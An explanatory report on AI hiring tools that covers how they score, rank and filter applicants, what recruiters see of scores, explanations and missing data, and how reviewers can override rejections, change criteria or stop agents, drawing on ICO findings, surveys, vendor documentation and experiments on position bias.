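# Human Override and Visibility in AI Hiring Tools

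## How hiring tools score, rank and filter applicants

A ranking tool is software that scores, orders or filters job applicants. Some ranking tools apply fixed rules, some use a statistical model trained on past records, and newer ones use a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Employers use ranking tools mostly because they receive more applications than their staff can read. *Does fair ranking lead to fair recruitment outcomes?* (Fabris, Rus and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 estimate that corporate vacancies often draw more than 200 applications each.

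Employers that use AI hiring tools usually say that a person makes the final decision. This reviewer is the recruiter or hiring manager, who may accept or change the tool's output. How much the reviewer decides depends heavily on what the tool has already done with the applications.

### The stages of hiring

*Resume-ing Control* (Surati, Bellini and Black, 2026) divides recruitment into five stages. In job design, someone, typically the hiring manager, defines the job's responsibilities. In sourcing, recruiters advertise the job or approach people directly. Screening compares application materials with the requirements. Applicants who pass may go on to an interview, and the hiring manager then picks someone for an offer.

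A language model may influence hiring well before screening, by drafting the job advert, the list of qualifications and the interview rubric. Surati and colleagues interviewed 22 US recruiters in late 2025, nearly all of them chosen because they used generative AI. The main finding was that the recruiters believed they kept final authority, although AI had already shaped the criteria by which they judged people.

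The best description of the later stages comes from *Recruitment rewired*, a March 2026 report by the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which gathered evidence from more than 30 employers. Its *Key findings* chapter lists tools that score CVs and written applications, games and psychometric tests that measure skills or personality, and software that scores interview transcripts or predicts personality from the language and tone of a video interview. Employers mostly used these tools early in the process, before applicants had any direct contact with a person. They used them for vacancies that attract many applicants, and for graduate and early-career posts, where CVs give employers little information.

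### How many employers use them

There are few good figures on how many employers use AI in hiring. The most direct official ones are in *KI in Jobsuche und Recruiting* (2026) by AMOSA, which monitors the labour market for a group of Swiss cantonal authorities. AMOSA surveyed 663 employers at the end of 2025, though the sample was not representative. Thirteen per cent used AI somewhere in recruiting, mostly to help with job adverts. Among employers with 250 or more staff, nearly a quarter used it. Only 3.6% of all those surveyed, or about 24 employers, used AI to screen or pre-select applicants.

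In Germany, the ifo Institute, an economic research institute, surveys HR departments every quarter with the staffing firm Randstad. *Der Einsatz Künstlicher Intelligenz im HR-Bereich* (Hennrich and Schaller, 2025) covers the round on AI, and Randstad (2025) published the detailed results from 538 HR managers. Among firms that use AI in recruiting, 33% used it to analyse CVs or questionnaires and 31% used it to pre-select applicants. These figures look much larger than the Swiss 3.6% because they are shares of AI users. As a share of AI users, the Swiss figure is about 28% (3.6 out of 13), so the two surveys agree fairly well.

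*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18% of US firms used AI in some business function between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when weighted by employment. About 117,000 businesses answered, a response rate of around 10%. The 18% figure is a rough upper limit on the share of firms that have formally adopted AI for hiring. It does not capture all informal use, because Bonney and colleagues also found workers using AI at firms that had not adopted it, as a recruiter might by pasting CVs into a chatbot.

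These figures are all about a year old, and they count employers, not applicants. An applicant's chance of being ranked by a tool is probably higher than the share of employers that use one, because the large employers that use AI most also tend to receive the most applications.

### From application to decision

The ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) describes how the process usually works. The employer's system analyses each application for certain words, skills or qualifications, then scores, ranks or filters it. High scorers may go on to interview, and an application below a set threshold may fail before a recruiter can review it.

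The software first parses the CV, extracting its text and sorting it into fields such as job titles, dates and qualifications, which are kept alongside the answers to any application questions. Parsing can miss a job or a date if the CV has an unusual layout. If later steps use the fields instead of the original document, a nurse whose professional registration was missed is scored as if they had none.

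Next the tool computes a score. In the simplest design it is a weighted sum:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

A weighted score multiplies an applicant's mark on each feature by that feature's weight, then adds the results. The suitability or "fit" scores in the ICO's chapter *Meaningful human involvement* work roughly this way, with the recruiter setting weights for traits such as being adaptable or resourceful. Suppose skills count for 0.5, experience for 0.3 and written answers for 0.2, and an applicant has marks of 80, 60 and 90. The score is 40 + 18 + 18 = 76. If the weights on skills and experience are swapped, the same applicant gets 24 + 30 + 18 = 72. An employer that rejects everyone below 74 would keep this applicant under the first set of weights and reject them under the second, and the weights were chosen before anyone applied.

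Hiring tools rank applicants by sorting their scores. Fabris and colleagues explain that developers usually treat this as a search problem and put the applicants most likely to be relevant at the top, as a search engine does with web pages. A bare ranked list leaves out the gaps between scores. Applicants 1 and 2 may be ten points apart and applicants 200 and 201 a tenth of a point apart, but the list shows both pairs as one place apart.

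The last step is the cut-off, the score or rank below which the employer rejects applicants or, in practice, does not look at them. Some employers choose a cut-off, while for others it depends on where the reviewer stops reading. If the screen shows 25 names at a time and the reviewer stops after eight screens, the cut-off is rank 200. Position bias, the tendency to choose items near the top of a list because they are near the top, pushes the effective cut-off higher still. The ICO frequently saw evidence that hiring managers were unlikely to look at the scores or responses of low-scoring applicants. In one of its case studies, the tool marks applicants red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review them all but starts with the greens and only glances at the reds before rejecting them.

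A rejection is automatic if it takes effect without anyone having considered that applicant, even if a person clicks once to send several hundred rejections. Data protection law has a related category, the solely automated decision, which depends on whether a person was meaningfully involved. Employers often misjudge whether their tools make decisions or only support them. Most of those the ICO spoke to thought their tools only supported decisions, but according to the *Introduction* to its findings, the regulator concluded that 16 of the 37 employers it contacted were probably letting the tools make them. It had picked the 37 as likely users, so the proportion does not apply to employers in general.

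### Kinds of tool

The simplest tool is the knock-out question, which recruiters also call a "kill question". The applicant answers yes or no, for instance on whether they have the right to work in the country, and the wrong answer ends the application. Anyone can read the rule and predict its result. The ICO does not count the outcome as a decision, reasoning that the software applies a fixed rule and evaluates nothing. A knock-out question can still reject suitable applicants if the requirement is unnecessary for the job or if they misread the question.

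A trained matching model learns its weights from past data, typically old applications paired with their outcomes, so its scores depend heavily on which outcome is chosen. The ICO mentions tools that predict how likely a candidate is to succeed in the recruiter's own selection process. These tools predict recruiters' decisions rather than job performance. If earlier recruiters passed over people with career gaps, the model will tend to give such applicants lower scores, regardless of how well they would have done the job. The reviewer usually sees the score with little explanation of how it was produced.

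An employer needs no hiring history to screen applicants with a language model. It writes an instruction containing the job description and the criteria, adds the application, and asks for a score with reasons. A general chatbot is enough. Of the 22 recruiters whom Surati and colleagues interviewed, 14 named ChatGPT among their tools, though they used it for many things besides screening. The model generates the reasons as text, so they may not describe what produced the score, even though they make it look easier to check than a bare number. Running the same CV again, or slightly changing the instruction, can give a different result.

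An agent is a language model that can also take actions. It might search for candidates, screen them, write to them, book interviews and update their status in the applicant tracking system, the database where the employer manages applications. One of the 22 recruiters named a service of this kind. Someone has to open an ordinary ranked list before its scores have any consequence, but an agent can go straight from score to rejection message unless the employer builds in a pause.

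Many employers combine several of these, with knock-out questions at the front and a model behind them.

### One vacancy, 1,000 applicants

In an invented example, a vacancy attracts 1,000 applicants. Knock-out questions remove 150 of them. The tool scores and sorts the remaining 850, of whom 200 reach the cut-off of 74 and 650 score too low. The tool has therefore set aside 800 applicants. The reviewer works through the other 200, invites 20 to interview and hires one. The figure of 1,000 keeps the arithmetic easy but is on the high side, since the ICO's example of a company with around 10,000 applications for 100 early-career roles comes to 100 per role.

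A person could step in at any of these points:

| Point in the process | What happens | What a person could do |
|---|---|---|
| Before the vacancy opens | The employer sets questions, weights and cut-off | Drop a needless requirement, or try the tool on old applications |
| Knock-out questions | 150 of 1,000 drop out | Check for misread questions and wrong clicks |
| Parsing and scoring | 850 receive a score | Correct a parsing error and rescore |
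| Cut-off | 200 advance, 650 fall below | Move the cut-off, or read applications beneath it |
| Review of the list | The reviewer picks 20 of the 200 | Prefer a lower-ranked applicant to a higher-ranked one |
| Rejection messages | 800 rejections go out | Hold the batch and look through it first |
| After rejection | An applicant objects | Reopen the application |

The reviewer routinely picks from the 200. Nearly everything else in the right-hand column happens only if someone looks for a problem.

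A reviewer overrides a hiring tool by changing the outcome its output would otherwise have led to for an applicant, for example by opening the application at rank 430 and inviting that person to interview. To know that this application might be worth opening, the reviewer needs some view of the system state, meaning what the tool is doing and has done. This includes its criteria, version, cut-off, missing data and errors, and which applicants it has set aside. A notice that 40 CVs failed to parse, for instance, would show part of the system state.

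Reviewers can rely on a tool's advice too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice without checking it enough, even when it is wrong. For example, a reviewer might reject an applicant who scored 41 but whose CV plainly meets every requirement. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when following it would give better results. A reviewer who sees the tool misjudge one applicant might ignore its rankings from then on and choose worse applicants as a result.

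The selection-rate ratio is one group's selection rate divided by another's, so 1 means equal rates. If 500 women and 500 men apply and the tool advances 80 women and 120 men, the rates are 16% and 24% and the ratio is 0.67. Fabris and colleagues use a related measure, the difference between the two rates divided by the larger one, which here is 0.33, or 1 minus the ratio. They compute it on the applicants whom people actually shortlist, and they object to the common practice of measuring a tool's scores and calling the result an outcome. In the invented vacancy, the ratio calculated from the 200 applicants the tool advances could be quite different from the ratio calculated from the 20 the reviewer invites.

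### Why wrong rejections stay hidden

Suppose 250 of the 1,000 applicants could do the job well. The tool advances 130 of them, along with 70 applicants who could not, and sets aside the other 120 who could.

The employer will discover some of the 70 mistakes, because the reviewer reads those applications, interviewers meet a few of the applicants, and a manager will probably notice within months if one of them is hired. But the employer never interviews the 120 applicants or sees them work, and it has no reason to wonder about them once a competent person fills the post.

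The employer can therefore estimate from its records that 130 of the 200 advanced applicants, or 65%, were suitable, but it cannot tell that the tool missed 120 of the 250 suitable people, or 48%. If the pool had contained 370 suitable people and the tool had still advanced only 130 of them, it would have missed 240, and the employer would still see 65%.

Employers told the ICO that candidates were more engaged and performed better in the final stages, and that retention improved because the tool had filtered for the "right" people early on. These reported benefits concern only applicants who got through. The ICO's own work looked at how employers run the process and did not cover outcomes, so it does not supply the missing information about rejected applicants either.

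Rejected applicants are badly placed to supply the missing information. Focus groups suggested to the ICO that jobseekers do not always know how employers use AI and automation, and most of the privacy notices it reviewed were too vague for jobseekers to find out. An applicant who receives a standard rejection cannot tell whether it resulted from a parsing error or strong competition. Applicants in the UK can ask for a person to review an automated decision, but they first have to suspect that the decision was automated.

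Retraining a matching model can make its errors permanent. If a developer updates the model with data on how new hires performed, the data include only people whom an earlier version or a reviewer let through. If the model wrongly gives low scores to people with career gaps, the data will include few examples of such people performing well, unless someone advances applicants who scored below the cut-off.

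## What the reviewer sees of the ranking and the system's state

A reviewer has to notice a tool's mistake before correcting it, and different mistakes show up in different places. If the software missed a nurse's professional registration, the reviewer can see the error by checking the original CV. If the employer put too much weight on years of experience, every score may look right, and only someone who can see the weights could find the problem.

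| What the screen may show | Error a reviewer could catch with it |
|---|---|
| Score or colour band | A low mark for someone whose CV plainly meets the requirements |
| Order of the list | A weak applicant placed well above a strong one |
| Full profile instead of a summary | Relevant experience that the summary leaves out |
| Reasons for the score | A requirement marked "not met" that the applicant does meet |
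| Uncertainty | A near-tie treated as a clear difference |
| Criteria and weights | A needless requirement, or too much weight on a minor one |
| Version | A comparison between scores that came from different rules |
| Parsing failures | A missing score, or a score based on an incomplete record |
| Applicants set aside | Suitable people below the cut-off |

Few reviewers get all of these. Greenhouse and Workday (2026), which both sell recruitment software, publish manuals describing the software's screens in some detail. The manuals are the suppliers' own accounts, and employers can leave some features switched off.

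### Bands and grades

Greenhouse's Talent Matching feature sorts applicants into strong, good, partial and limited matches, with a fifth group for those who need manual review. The supplier says each group is listed by application date. This avoids suggesting that the 40th applicant is better than the 41st, but it hides how close someone came to the next group. Position bias would then favour people because of when they applied, which is unrelated to how well they would do the job.

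Workday's HiredScore product grades candidates from A to D. According to Workday's *Concept* (2023), a help page on the grades, an A means the candidate meets or exceeds the basic requirements, and a D means they do not meet them. Recruiters can sort or filter by grade. Workday warns that C and D candidates may still suit the job, such as an engineer who lacks the required master's degree but has more relevant experience than the A and B candidates. It also recommends screening by grade because candidates with top grades are the most likely to reach an interview. This is weak evidence that the grades are accurate, since recruiters who read A candidates' applications first would interview more of them even if the grades were meaningless.

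A third supplier, Dayforce, also grades external applicants. Dayforce's *View Candidate Grades* (2025) explains that the grade depends partly on the job description, so the same person can get different grades for different jobs. The grading AI also draws on the employer's hiring practices, according to *How Candidate Grades Are Determined* (Dayforce, 2025). A reviewer who sees a B cannot tell how much of it comes from the applicant's qualifications rather than the habits of earlier recruiters.

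### How the order of the list affects who gets picked

Fabris and colleagues tested several of these display choices in an experiment. They recruited 142 people through Prolific, a crowdsourcing platform, and asked them to shortlist either one or three candidates from a list of 10 or 20 for each of ten jobs. The researchers invented the profiles and had other crowdworkers rate them without seeing names, employers or universities. Those ratings determined the ranking.

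For five of the jobs, including driver and warehouse specialist, the candidates were all about equally suitable by design. For the other five, including paediatric nurse and frontend developer, suitability varied widely. If position and suitability made no difference, half of the picks would come from the lower half of the list. The actual shares were much lower:

| What varied | Picks from the lower half |
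|---|---|
| Suitability varied widely, or only a little | 18%, or 31% |
| Summary with details on a click, or full profile | 22%, or 27% |
| List of 20, or list of 10 | 23%, or 26% |
| One person to pick, or three | 23%, or 26% |
| Told that an AI chose the list, or not told | 24%, or 25% |

The 18% partly reflects good judgement, because the better candidates were nearer the top. The 31% is better evidence of position bias, because those candidates were meant to be equally suitable and people still took more than two-thirds of their picks from the upper half. Small differences in the ratings may explain some of this.

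Showing full profiles instead of summaries raised the share of picks from the lower half of the ranking by five percentage points. Fabris and colleagues had expected full profiles to worsen position bias, because a longer page needs more scrolling. The summaries gave only a name and the latest job and degree, and participants had to click for the rest. Removing the click seems to have mattered more than the extra scrolling.

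Telling participants that an AI had selected the list from 100 applicants made no significant difference, so such a label is unlikely to make reviewers look further down the list. People may assume that any list of candidates is in a useful order, whether or not the screen mentions AI.

The experiment also measured who lost out. Names marked candidates as European or non-European, and the researchers compared three orderings. One went by suitability alone. A "discriminatory" ordering filled each place from the European candidates with a probability of 80%, taking the best remaining person from the chosen group, and a "positive action" ordering did the reverse. The measure was the gap in selection rates mentioned earlier, which the researchers call relative demographic disparity (rdd):

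rdd = [P(shortlisted | European) − P(shortlisted | non-European)] ÷ the larger of the two probabilities

An rdd of zero means equal chances, and a positive value means that Europeans did better. The discriminatory ordering gave an rdd of 0.41 where participants picked mostly from near the top, so a non-European candidate had roughly 59% of a European's chance of being picked. The same kind of ordering gave only 0.04 where picks were spread more evenly.

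Much of this follows from position bias itself, since people who pick from the top will pick whichever group is there. Fabris and colleagues divided the results into high and low position bias based on what participants did, so the figures do not show that a better screen would take an employer from 0.41 to 0.04. The positive action results are more surprising. Even with strong position bias, putting non-European candidates at the top gave an rdd of 0.02, which is close to equal chances rather than an advantage, so something besides the order was holding them back.

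How the profiles read probably explains part of this. Non-European candidates with European employers and universities had an 18% chance of being shortlisted, compared with 17% for Europeans and 12% for recent migrants. The migrants' profiles named foreign organisations and used less common terms, such as "production worker" where the advert had "factory operative". Crowdworkers who rated the profiles without names or organisations also gave the migrants lower marks, although the researchers had designed the profiles to be equally suitable. Unusual wording can therefore lower both an applicant's score and the reviewer's opinion of them.

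Some employers hide part of this information. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) describes Jobindex, a Danish job portal and recruitment agency, which masks names, photos, dates of birth and gender in its CV database. Its recruiters see a list of recommended candidates before they start their own search, though they can ignore it. Masking names would not have helped the recent migrants much, because their employers and universities would still be visible.

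The participants were crowdworkers reading short, simplified profiles, and the longest list had 20 names. Professional recruiters tend to look further down a list than ordinary searchers, but they face much longer lists. The direction of the effects is more likely to carry over to real hiring than their size.

### What recruiters think the order means

Fabris and colleagues also watched 12 recruiters shortlist from lists of ten while thinking aloud, and then interviewed them. Most worked from the top down. Four said that neither the order nor candidates' demographics would affect their choice, while five stressed how much the top places matter when time is short.

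Most of the 12 guessed wrongly how the list was sorted. They assumed it went by years of experience or by the number of matching skills, but it used an overall rating that combined experience, education and skills. Nothing on the screen corrected them. A recruiter who wants someone experienced, and believes the list runs from most to least experienced, has good reason to stop reading early.

The researchers found these recruiters among people who had shown interest in a training programme on algorithmic hiring, so recruiters in general probably know less about how rankings work. A line above the list stating what it is sorted by would be easy to add and might prevent this mistake.

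### Opening a profile

According to its manual, Workday shows a parsed version of the CV next to the job description. All parsed CVs have the same layout, which makes them quicker to compare. The original document is under a separate Attachments tab. A recruiter can select an "insight", such as having worked at a Fortune 500 company, and the software highlights the matching part of the parsed CV. This makes a big-name employer easy to spot whether or not the job requires one.

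Workday's *Wednesday, 5th August* (2026), a release note, announced a more detailed view called Fit & Gap for customers who opt in. A language model checks each qualification against the parsed CV, and the screen lists which requirements the applicant meets, with an explanation and pointers to the relevant parts of the profile. Applicants who meet all the basic qualifications get an A or B, and the rest get a C or D. Misreading one basic qualification could therefore move an applicant from the top of the list to the bottom half.

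Fit & Gap should make some of these errors easy to find. If the screen marks "five years' experience" as not met and the parsed CV lists seven, a reviewer can see the contradiction. But if parsing dropped a job, the explanation and the parsed CV will contain the same error, and the reviewer would have to open the original CV to find it.

Greenhouse's side panel breaks the match down into experience, industries and skills, for instance "Calibrated skills matched: 2 of 4". It also displays the CV with matching and similar keywords highlighted. To identify a wrongly rejected applicant, a reviewer usually has to find what the software missed, which the highlights do not show. In this example, the reviewer would have to read the unhighlighted text for the other two skills, which the applicant may have described in words the software did not recognise.

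Other suppliers offer something similar. Dayforce displays a "report card" with each grade, according to its *Configure the Candidate Grade Enabled Client Property* (2026). HR Brew's *LinkedIn's first agent Hiring Assistant expands availability globally after first year* (2025) reports that LinkedIn's recruiting agent sets out relevant skills and competencies when it recommends candidates.

Independent researchers Kalff and Simbeck (2025), in *Explained, yet misunderstood*, examined the dashboards that HR software suppliers advertise and found that most gave no explicit notice that AI had produced the results. On one, the top-ranked candidate had an A grade but a much lower "skill match" than the candidates below. A reviewer could see the mismatch but couldn't tell whether the ranking was wrong or had used another criterion.

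### Do explanations help reviewers find errors?

On current evidence, explanations make people more willing to accept a tool's advice, and do little to help them spot when it is wrong.

The most direct test in hiring slightly predates the newest products. *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* (Cecil, Lermer and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments with 1,403 students and HR employees. Participants used a list of criteria to judge 16 CVs for a post as head of quality management. Exactly half of the applicants qualified, so every decision had a right answer. Three of the experiments compared AI advice with and without an explanation, and a quarter of the advice was wrong.

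In two of the three, the explanation was a heatmap that coloured the words the system treated as important. The third used bars showing how far the applicant met each criterion, which is closer to what suppliers now offer. Participants decided correctly 71% to 73% of the time with no advice, but only 61% to 63% of the time when the AI's advice was wrong. Explanations did not make them less likely to follow the wrong advice, although they had the CV and the criteria to check it against.

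Kalff and Simbeck tested HR managers' understanding rather than their decisions. They rebuilt part of a real ranking dashboard and showed it to 410 HR managers in Germany, first without explanations and then with one of three kinds. The explanations showed either the important features behind the result, what would have to change for a different result, or the model's general ranking criteria. The managers rated the dashboard and judged five factual statements about it, with "you can't tell" as an option.

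All three explanations raised the managers' ratings of the dashboard for qualities such as trustworthiness and usefulness, but mostly did not improve their understanding. Showing the ranking criteria made understanding worse, whatever the managers' knowledge of AI. Those who rated their own knowledge as moderate, for example, went from 2.68 correct answers out of five to 2.20. Understanding clearly improved only among managers with high self-rated knowledge who saw the important features. They went from 1.98 to 3.35, but had started unusually low, so some of the rise may be chance.

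The drop with ranking criteria suggests that transparency is not simply a matter of showing more. Tiredness could have contributed, since everyone saw the plain dashboard first, but there was no significant drop among managers who saw the important features. A general description of how a model works may make people overestimate how well they understand a particular result. Whoever sets or checks the criteria still has to see them, but showing them beside each applicant may not help.

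A newer experiment shows that explanations can improve results without helping people find errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Explanations increased how often participants followed correct advice, from 69.9% to 74.6%, but did not significantly change how often they rejected wrong advice (40.0% without explanations, 37.7% with them).

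Of every 100 pieces of advice, 75 are right and 25 are wrong. Without explanations, people would follow about 52 of the right ones and reject 10 of the wrong ones, making 62 good decisions. With explanations, they would follow 56 and reject 9, making 65. An employer that measured only overall accuracy would conclude that explanations had improved its reviewers' judgement, when they had only made reviewers more likely to follow advice, whether it was right or wrong.

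Mishra and colleagues also tried showing separate assessments of the car's photos and its specifications. When the two agreed, participants caught only 25% of wrong advice, compared with 37.5% when they saw just the combined result. Both assessments came from the same model, and their agreement did not indicate whether the advice was correct. A hiring screen with green ticks for skills, experience and industry could have the same effect, because the ticks look like three separate confirmations but may all rest on one model's reading of one CV.

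Findings about cars may not apply to hiring, and professional recruiters may check more carefully than online participants. They may also check less, since Workday promotes Fit & Gap partly as a way to assess applicants faster with less manual effort. An explanation is most useful for finding errors when it makes a specific claim that the reviewer can compare with the original CV, such as "no nursing registration found" rather than "adaptability: 62". Even then, Cecil and colleagues' results suggest that many people will accept the claim without checking it.

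### Close calls

Neither Greenhouse's guide to match scores nor Workday's help page on grades mentions a margin of error. The omission matters most near a cut-off. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) notes that when firms screen very large numbers of CVs for one post, many applicants are likely to score close to it. It argues that models should leave unclear cases to a person, accepting the extra cost in order to reject fewer qualified people.

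A tool could detect some close calls by comparing the same two CVs twice, with their order swapped the second time. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) tested four language models on pairs of CVs and found that all four chose the stronger one more often when it came second. Two of the models chose it less than half the time when it came first. The software can therefore have its own position bias. If swapping the CVs changes the answer, the tool should display a tie.

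There is little evidence on how recruiters would respond to ties or error margins. Some might read both applications carefully, and others might choose whichever applicant is listed higher. Greenhouse's "needs manual review" label sends some applicants to a person, but it is for applicants the software did not score, not those it scored with little confidence.

### Criteria, versions and missing scores

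In Greenhouse, the hiring team lists the skills it wants and sets the importance of each with a slider. Greenhouse recommends listing four to six skills. According to its FAQ, the software blocks protected attributes such as gender, and warns about skills that might act as proxies for them or that it cannot extract from a CV. These warnings go to whoever writes the criteria, who may not be the person reading applications. In its *Operational readiness guide*, Greenhouse asks employers to decide which users can see the results and which can change the criteria.

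Scores can also change while a vacancy is open. When someone edits the criteria, Greenhouse recalculates the scores of everyone still at the application review stage, so a partial match may become a good match. Applicants rejected before the edit have presumably left that stage and would not get new scores. Employers can turn on a history that records who changed the criteria and when, and which version applied to a given score. A reviewer could at least use it to work out which rejections to revisit.

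Workday customers may have two grading methods running at once. After an employer adopts Fit & Gap throughout the company, new vacancies use it while those already open stay on the old method. A recruiter who handles both will see the same letter grades on both lists, although the software calculates them differently. *Can AI Judge You?* found that the cut-off on a 0–100 scale also varied with the language model, from 53 to 73, so an applicant with 60 could pass with one model and fail with another. An employer that changes models but keeps its old cut-off has changed its standard, perhaps without anyone noticing.

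Reviewers can misread missing scores. HiredScore gives no grade if the CV is absent or in an unsupported format, if the vacancy has no job description, or if the vacancy is for campus or graduate recruitment. For legal reasons, Dayforce does not display grades for applicants who live in New York City. A blank in these systems does not mean a low grade, but a reviewer who filters for As and Bs will exclude ungraded applicants along with those graded D. Greenhouse puts unscored applicants in a separate, labelled group, which makes them harder to overlook.

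Partial failures are more dangerous, because software that reads only eight of a CV's nine entries still produces an ordinary-looking score. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026), a review of 40 works on recruitment AI, identifies this as a general weakness in how people evaluate such systems, since final scores conceal failures at earlier steps. Showing reviewers how many jobs, dates and qualifications the software extracted from each CV would give them some chance of noticing these failures.

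An applicant can also be temporarily missing from the list. Workday's *FAQ* (2023) states that new applicants usually appear in HiredScore within 15 minutes but can take up to 24 hours. A recruiter who finishes the list on the afternoon a vacancy closes may not have seen every applicant.

### Applicants the tool has set aside

Greenhouse says that its software never rejects anyone automatically, so limited matches stay on the list until a person acts. Other systems remove low scorers before a reviewer sees anything. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) presented both arrangements to job seekers, as "AI suggests, human decides" and "AI screens applicants first, human decides". The job seekers preferred the first, which is the only one that lets a person see the applications the AI would reject. They preferred it by about the same margin whether the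 system's error rate was 10% or 30%.

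## How a reviewer overrides a score, a rank or a rejection

A reviewer who finds a mistake can correct it in several ways, and some affect far more applicants than others. Moving one person to the next stage changes one outcome, while lowering the cut-off might change hundreds. Current recruitment software usually works like this:

| Override | Who can usually do it | If a rejection has already gone out | Record it leaves |
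|---|---|---|---|
| Advance a low-ranked applicant | Recruiter or hiring manager | Does not arise, since the applicant is still in the running | New stage, sometimes a corrected score with a note |
| Reject a high-ranked applicant | Recruiter or hiring manager | Most products can undo the rejection, but not the email | Rejection reason |
| Reverse an automatic rejection | Recruiter | Usually possible, but someone has to write to the applicant | The original rejection, often with the rule behind it, and the new stage |
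| Change the criteria or cut-off | Often only people with editing rights over the vacancy | Rarely brings anyone back | Sometimes a history of versions |
| Stop the tool | Often only an administrator | Brings nobody back | The tool's current status |

### Advancing or rejecting one person

Most products store an applicant's score separately from their progress. According to Workday's manual, a recruiter using HiredScore clicks a check mark to advance an applicant or an x to reject them, whatever their grade. The recruiter can also change the grade and give a reason, which the software displays in a tooltip. If the recruiter advances an applicant with a D and leaves the grade unchanged, the applicant will still be at the bottom of the list when a colleague sorts by grade.

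Other suppliers let reviewers correct the AI's result on a single criterion. Recruitee's *Get started with the Screening Assistant* describes an "Edit manually" button that lets a reviewer override one result and note the reason. The note replaces the AI's result, and the whole team can see it. Ashby's *AI-Assisted Application Review* describes how to flag an evaluation as incorrect or misleading, but the reviewer still has to advance the applicant separately.

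Rejecting a high-ranked applicant takes the same clicks as rejecting a low-ranked one. According to Ashby's *Application Review*, a reviewer must choose a reason before rejecting anyone. The reason alone does not show whether the reviewer overrode the tool, because "insufficient experience" can be recorded for an applicant who met every criterion or one who met none. To count overrides, an employer also needs the score from the time of the decision. Greenhouse can export that score and the tool's reasoning for each applicant the team advanced or rejected.

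Workday's *HiredScore AI for Recruiting* lists a "Candidate Fast Lane" that automatically advances top-rated applicants to the hiring manager. No reviewer looks at these applicants first, so the hiring manager is the first person who could notice a mistaken A grade.

### Reversing an automatic rejection

Ashby's *Auto-Reject Applications* describes rules that reject people as soon as they apply, based on their answers to application questions. The software moves these applicants to an archive, where recruiters can filter for them, and logs the move as "Ashby Bot". The employer can delay the rejection email by a set number of business days, and a recruiter can edit or delete it before it is sent. If the email is delayed, a recruiter who checks the archive daily could reverse a mistaken rejection before the applicant hears about it.

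According to *Knockout questions* from Kula, another supplier, a recruiter reverses a rejection by moving the applicant to a different stage, and the activity feed shows which rule rejected them. But rejected applicants never appear under "All Stages", so the recruiter has to filter for them. Kula can also reject people for a low AI score, and according to its *Managing rejection reasons*, recruiters cannot select the reason "Below AI score threshold" themselves. The employer's records therefore distinguish these automatic rejections from human ones.

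Some products don't let a reviewer reverse a rejection. Rezoomo's *How to Undo an Accidental Candidate Rejection* tells customers that they cannot undo one and should message the candidate to explain. JOIN's *Rejecting candidates* describes an undo button that returns the applicant to their previous stage. Undoing a rejection sends no message, so an applicant who has already read it will not know they are being considered again unless someone writes to them. JOIN sends automated rejections the next morning, which gives employers time to catch mistakes, but it sends manual ones immediately unless the recruiter schedules them.

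Guide's scheduling software, which connects to Greenhouse, reacts as soon as someone marks an applicant as rejected, so it may cancel interviews before a delayed rejection email arrives. If the recruiter then reverses the rejection in Greenhouse, Guide does not restore the scheduling.

### Changing the rules and rescoring

Correcting one applicant's result doesn't correct the results of others affected by the same error. Kula's *AI in application screening* describes software that could give applicants low marks for languages their CVs clearly listed, because the scoring left out the CV's languages section. Kula has since fixed this, but an employer that had been rejecting people by score would still need to find the affected applicants, rescore them and reopen their applications.

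A reviewer who finds a faulty rule may not be able to change it. In Kula, anyone who can edit the job can change the scoring attributes or the threshold, according to Kula's *Setting up AI screening criteria*. In Ashby, only administrators can change the AI criteria, including those with administrator access to a single vacancy. The Access Group's *Candidate scoring and auto-screening* tells customers to contact the company's support team to change any existing rule.

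Hiring tools often don't apply new criteria to the candidates who would benefit from them. Ashby re-evaluates "active" candidates after an edit, which presumably excludes those in the archive. Recruitee applies new criteria only to new applicants. Workable's help page contradicts itself. One passage says the software re-evaluates all candidates when a must-have changes, but another says earlier applicants keep their old score until a user selects "Re-evaluate". If the second passage is right, the list would mix scores from two sets of criteria, though a banner on each affected profile warns of this.

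A stricter rule can disqualify people who have already applied. When an employer turns on automatic disqualification in Workable, the software also applies it to eligible applicants from the previous seven days. It does not reprocess people it has already disqualified, so relaxing a rule does not automatically reinstate them. SAP's *Job Applications are Getting Disqualifying Unexpectedly (Pre-Screening Questions)* describes how, after recruiters add a disqualifying question to a live vacancy, the software disqualifies people who had answered all the original questions correctly.

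Rescoring may cost money too. Ashby charges one credit for each evaluation of a candidate, and its Foundations plan includes 1,500 credits a month, or 18,000 a year. For the vacancy with 1,000 applicants, scoring the 850 who pass the knock-out questions and then rescoring them once would take 1,700 credits.

### Stopping the tool

Workable lets users stop its agent for one applicant, one vacancy or the whole account. To stop it for a vacancy, a user needs permission both to edit the job and to manage the agent's actions. A recruiter who can only edit the job can send a request to a colleague with both permissions, and the agent presumably keeps running until that colleague responds. Workable says administrators can switch off AI for the whole account with immediate effect.

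A tool's scores can still influence recruiters after they stop the tool from acting. When a user stops Workable's agent on a vacancy, it sends no new messages and no longer advances or disqualifies candidates, but it keeps scoring them. Recruitee leaves old scores visible after an employer turns its assistant off. greytHR's *Can AI scoring be turned off for specific jobs?* says that it cannot, and suggests that recruiters use the ordinary candidate list instead.

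Applicants can sometimes opt out of AI evaluation. If an employer has enabled opt-outs in Greenhouse and an applicant opts out while their application is active, the software deletes their score and flags them for manual review, according to Greenhouse's permissions guide. Ashby skips the AI evaluation for people who opt out, but it alerts the employer only if the employer has set up an alert. Without one, reviewers who sort by score could easily overlook these applicants.

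### Agents and the time left to intervene

A reviewer who disagrees with an agent has to act before its next message goes out. Workable's agent can find, email, chat with and score candidates, then advance or disqualify them. Any manual activity on an applicant's file, even a comment, stops the agent from taking further action on that person. A reviewer can therefore take over easily, but may also do so by accident. For example, a recruiter who comments "nice portfolio" prevents the agent from asking that applicant about a missing certificate.

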